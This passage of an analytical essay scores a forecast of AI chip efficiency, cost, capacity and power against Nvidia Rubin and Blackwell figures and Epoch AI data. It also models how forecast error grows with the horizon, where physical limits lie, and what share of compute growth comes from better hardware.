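| Process node | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Everything else | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Product | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Dean named the right process and came close on its benefit. Each of the three FP16 factors was only slightly too high, but together they overshoot by 40% because errors in the same direction multiply. The large error is in the last row of factors, because Nvidia's engineers chose to use the new transistors for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit. Physical factors such as area and density change slowly and leak years in advance, but design choices don't. Here, those choices made the difference between a 1.6-fold and a 3.5-fold gain.

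Efficiency per unit of area therefore rose 2.0-fold in FP16 and 4.4-fold in TPP from the H100 to Rubin, against a forecast of 2.5-fold. Over the four years between the chips, that is growth of 19% and 45% a year, so the 1.35 looks too high when measured in FP16 and too low in TPP.

Dean's forecast for the Rubin GPU was 50% too high for performance but only 13% too high for efficiency, because it also overestimated power use. Dean expected each GPU to need about 3,300 watts of data-centre power, or 1.8 TFLOP/s of FP16 per watt. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of them, which is 2,500 watts each and 1.6 TFLOP/s per watt. Nvidia's figure assumes its own site design and power settings, so ordinary sites may be less efficient.

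At the chip level, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 in FP16. At 1.8 kilowatts it does 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with the B200's 2.25. That is well below the 5.4 expected in 2026 from extending Rahman's 40% trend from the H100. In FP8, however, performance per watt more than doubled from the B200 to Rubin, so FP16 may be following FP64 in becoming a poor measure of progress.

### Scoring it against the world's capacity

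Rubin is the newest chip, but the forecast was for the average one. For 2025 it put the average chip's performance per unit of area at 1.22 times the H100's. Most of the money that year went to Blackwell chips, which have 2.53 times the H100's 8-bit performance on about twice the area. That is 1.27 times the performance per unit of area, very close to the forecast. For 2026 the forecast was 1.64. If Rubin made up a tenth of Nvidia's silicon this year and Blackwell the rest, the average would be about 1.6 at 8 bits. This is a guess, because complete sales data for 2026 don't exist yet.

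Cost fell faster than Dean expected. He forecast that the hardware cost per H100-equivalent, including servers and networking, would drop from $40,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, so a dollar would buy 60% more computing power. Epoch AI's index of computing power per dollar, which covers only the chips, rose by 91%.

Total capacity was also somewhat above the forecast, which was that the industry would add 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and reach 18 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's sales data imply additions of 15.7 million measured by TPP, or 13.7 million if the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed. Sales since the start of 2023 total 22 or 20 million, depending on how the GB300 is counted, before adding older chips. The forecast for 2026 is that capacity will grow 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of its latest findings, reported in November that compute capacity had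 grown 2.6-fold in a year.

The forecast was worst on electricity. Its chip numbers were good enough to use, but its power figure was much too low for planning power stations. It predicted that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone required over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the combined TDP of its chips, so each H100-equivalent needed about 1,300 watts. Dean had allowed only 1,000 watts in total for an H100, which has a TDP of 700 watts.

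The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) judged compute growth "mostly on pace" with the group's own scenario, except perhaps for the largest training run. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimated overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed but excluded the late-2025 compute predictions from the comparison. The update's compute data dated from December, and one contributor had since become more optimistic about spending. The update contains no new estimate of chip efficiency.

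The AI Futures Project's newer, slower forecast of total capacity is unpublished, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe, draws on it. According to *Compute Forecast*, the 2025 forecast implied 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. An earlier draft by Europe 2031 gives the project's newer figure as 300 gigawatts. The starting point is higher, however, as Europe 2031 puts capacity at the beginning of 2026 at about 30 gigawatts, twice what Dean had projected.

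The revised outlook starts higher and ends lower because the growth rate falls. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in gigawatts will slow from 2.2-fold now (3.4-fold historically) to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that pattern advanced chips. If capacity instead kept growing 2.2-fold a year from 30 gigawatts, it would pass 700 gigawatts by the start of 2030. The assumption about how growth slows affects the forecast of total capacity far more than any plausible error in chip efficiency.

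### Why the error grows with the horizon

Forecasts become less accurate further into the future because each year adds new surprises and any error in the estimated growth rate is multiplied by the number of years. A forecast for next year can be off by about one year's surprises, but one for 2034 can be off by eight years' surprises plus eight times the error in the growth rate. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) gives a formula for how forecast error grows with time and tests it on more than 50 technologies.

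Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of efficiency, then

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t),

where μ, the drift, is the average growth per period and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent. If a year goes badly, the next year starts from the lower level, and nothing pulls efficiency back to an earlier trend line. To forecast τ periods ahead, the analyst starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The variance of the error is

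K² × (τ + τ² / m),

where m is the number of past changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that looks further ahead than its data look back owes most of its uncertainty to the growth rate.

Epoch AI's price-performance index covers 12 quarters, which gives 11 quarterly changes. Measured in natural logarithms, the changes average 0.084, equivalent to growth of 40% a year, and their standard deviation is 0.096. The table applies the formula, with 90% ranges from Student's t distribution.

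| Horizon | Error from future shocks | Error from the drift | Central gain | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1.4× | 0.9–2.1× |
| 2 years | 0.27 | 0.23 | 2.0× | 1.0–3.8× |
| 4 years | 0.38 | 0.46 | 3.9× | 1.3–11× |
| 8 years | 0.54 | 0.93 | 15× | 2.1–104× |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, would give a four-year gain of 3.4-fold to 7.6-fold. This is far narrower than the random walk's range of 1.3-fold to 11-fold, even though both come from the same 12 numbers. A regression treats each quarter's distance from the line as temporary, and the interval for its slope describes how well the data locate that line. The interval doesn't allow for the line to shift after the data end. The random walk's central growth rate is also lower, at 40%, because its estimated drift depends only on the first and last values.

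The wide range is only a rough guide. Three consecutive quarterly increases in the index exceeded 20%, and Farmer and Lafond's fuller model, which lets neighbouring shocks resemble each other, would give an even wider range. But forecasters also have information outside the index that could narrow it, since Nvidia's plans for the next two years are public and older chips stay available if a new one is poor value. Even so, the 0.9 at the bottom of the one-year range is possible. Performance per dollar falls whenever prices rise faster than performance, and Shilov reports that rising costs have already prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

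The best way to narrow the forecast range is to use a longer history. With 40 quarterly changes instead of 11 and shocks of the same size, the four-year range would shrink from a factor of about 3 in either direction to about 2.1. But a longer series of chips would include the arrival of matrix units, and the analyst would again have to decide whether to count it as drift or as a shock.

### Physical limits

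Exponential improvement in hardware cannot continue forever, and researchers at Epoch AI have twice tried to estimate its limit. *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) combined two models fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The first related a GPU's FP32 speed to its features, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the variation in speed. The second projected those features forward until transistors could shrink no further. Together, the models predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, with GPUs at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP32.

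Rubin does 130 TFLOP/s in FP32 on its general-purpose cores, so Nvidia reached the bottom of that range in 2026. Performance hasn't plateaued yet, since Rubin is about twice as fast as the B200 on this measure. More importantly, Rubin does 2,000 TFLOP/s in TF32 on its matrix units, twice the model's predicted ceiling, though with less precise inputs. A GPU can now also contain several dies, so the number of cores in a package depends less on the size of a transistor. The limit on transistors may well be real, but the model used it to predict a ceiling for a kind of arithmetic that AI developers had mostly stopped using.

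In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) instead used physics to estimate the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. They estimated the minimum energy per operation by considering three sources of energy use: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times that of processors at the time.

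Rubin's 35,000 TFLOP/s of dense FP4 at 1.8 kilowatts is 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which is below the limit by a factor of about 240. This factor is larger than 200 because most chips in 2023 had no 4-bit arithmetic, so their FP4 efficiency had to be inferred. Efficiency would reach the limit in 16 years if it grew 40% a year, and in 23 years at 27%. A large error in the estimated limit would therefore not affect a forecast to 2030, but it would matter a great deal for one to 2045, since constant 40% growth would reach the limit by then.

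Growth is likely to slow first because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* guesses that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. Extrapolation alone would put a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. This delay limits spending, and chips could keep improving in the meantime.

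### Hardware's share of the growth

Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 have new computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. Spending must then be growing about 1.68-fold, and on a log scale hardware's share of the growth in capacity is

ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 44%.

At 30% a year, the share would be 29%. The table repeats the calculation for other quantities.

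| What is growing | Growth per year | Part due to better hardware | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | 2.5× | 1.49× per dollar | 44% |
| Total capacity in Dean's forecast | 2.25× | 1.35× per unit of die area | 37% |
| Capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4× | 1.3–1.6× per watt | 21–34% |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5× | 1.43× per dollar | 22% |
| The same, with better algorithms | about 15× | 1.43× per dollar | 13% |

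The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which cites forecasts that the two companies' power capacity will grow 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026 and their computing capacity about fourfold. The fourth row is the ratio of two Epoch AI figures, fivefold growth in training computation and 3.5-fold growth in training cost.

Algorithms are the hardest part to measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of better chips, competition and better algorithms. After allowing for chips and competition, the paper attributes about a threefold annual gain to algorithms. The last row of the table multiplies this gain by the growth in training computation. The threefold figure is for running models, not training them, so the 13% is only a rough indication,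 but the error would have to be very large for hardware to be the main source of progress.

Growth in total computing power often comes more from shipping more chips than from improving each one. The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the number of chips rose by 65%, so the average TPU improved by only about 21%. Counting operations can also understate growth in what the hardware can do. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

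For now, a mistake about chip efficiency has a limited effect on a forecast of total computing. If performance per dollar grew 30% a year instead of 49% and spending grew as before, new capacity would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The effect becomes proportionally larger as construction slows. If the power capacity of the world's AI data centres grows only 25% in a year, as Europe 2031 projects by 2031, and performance per watt still rises 30%, better hardware would account for 54% of the growth in total computing.
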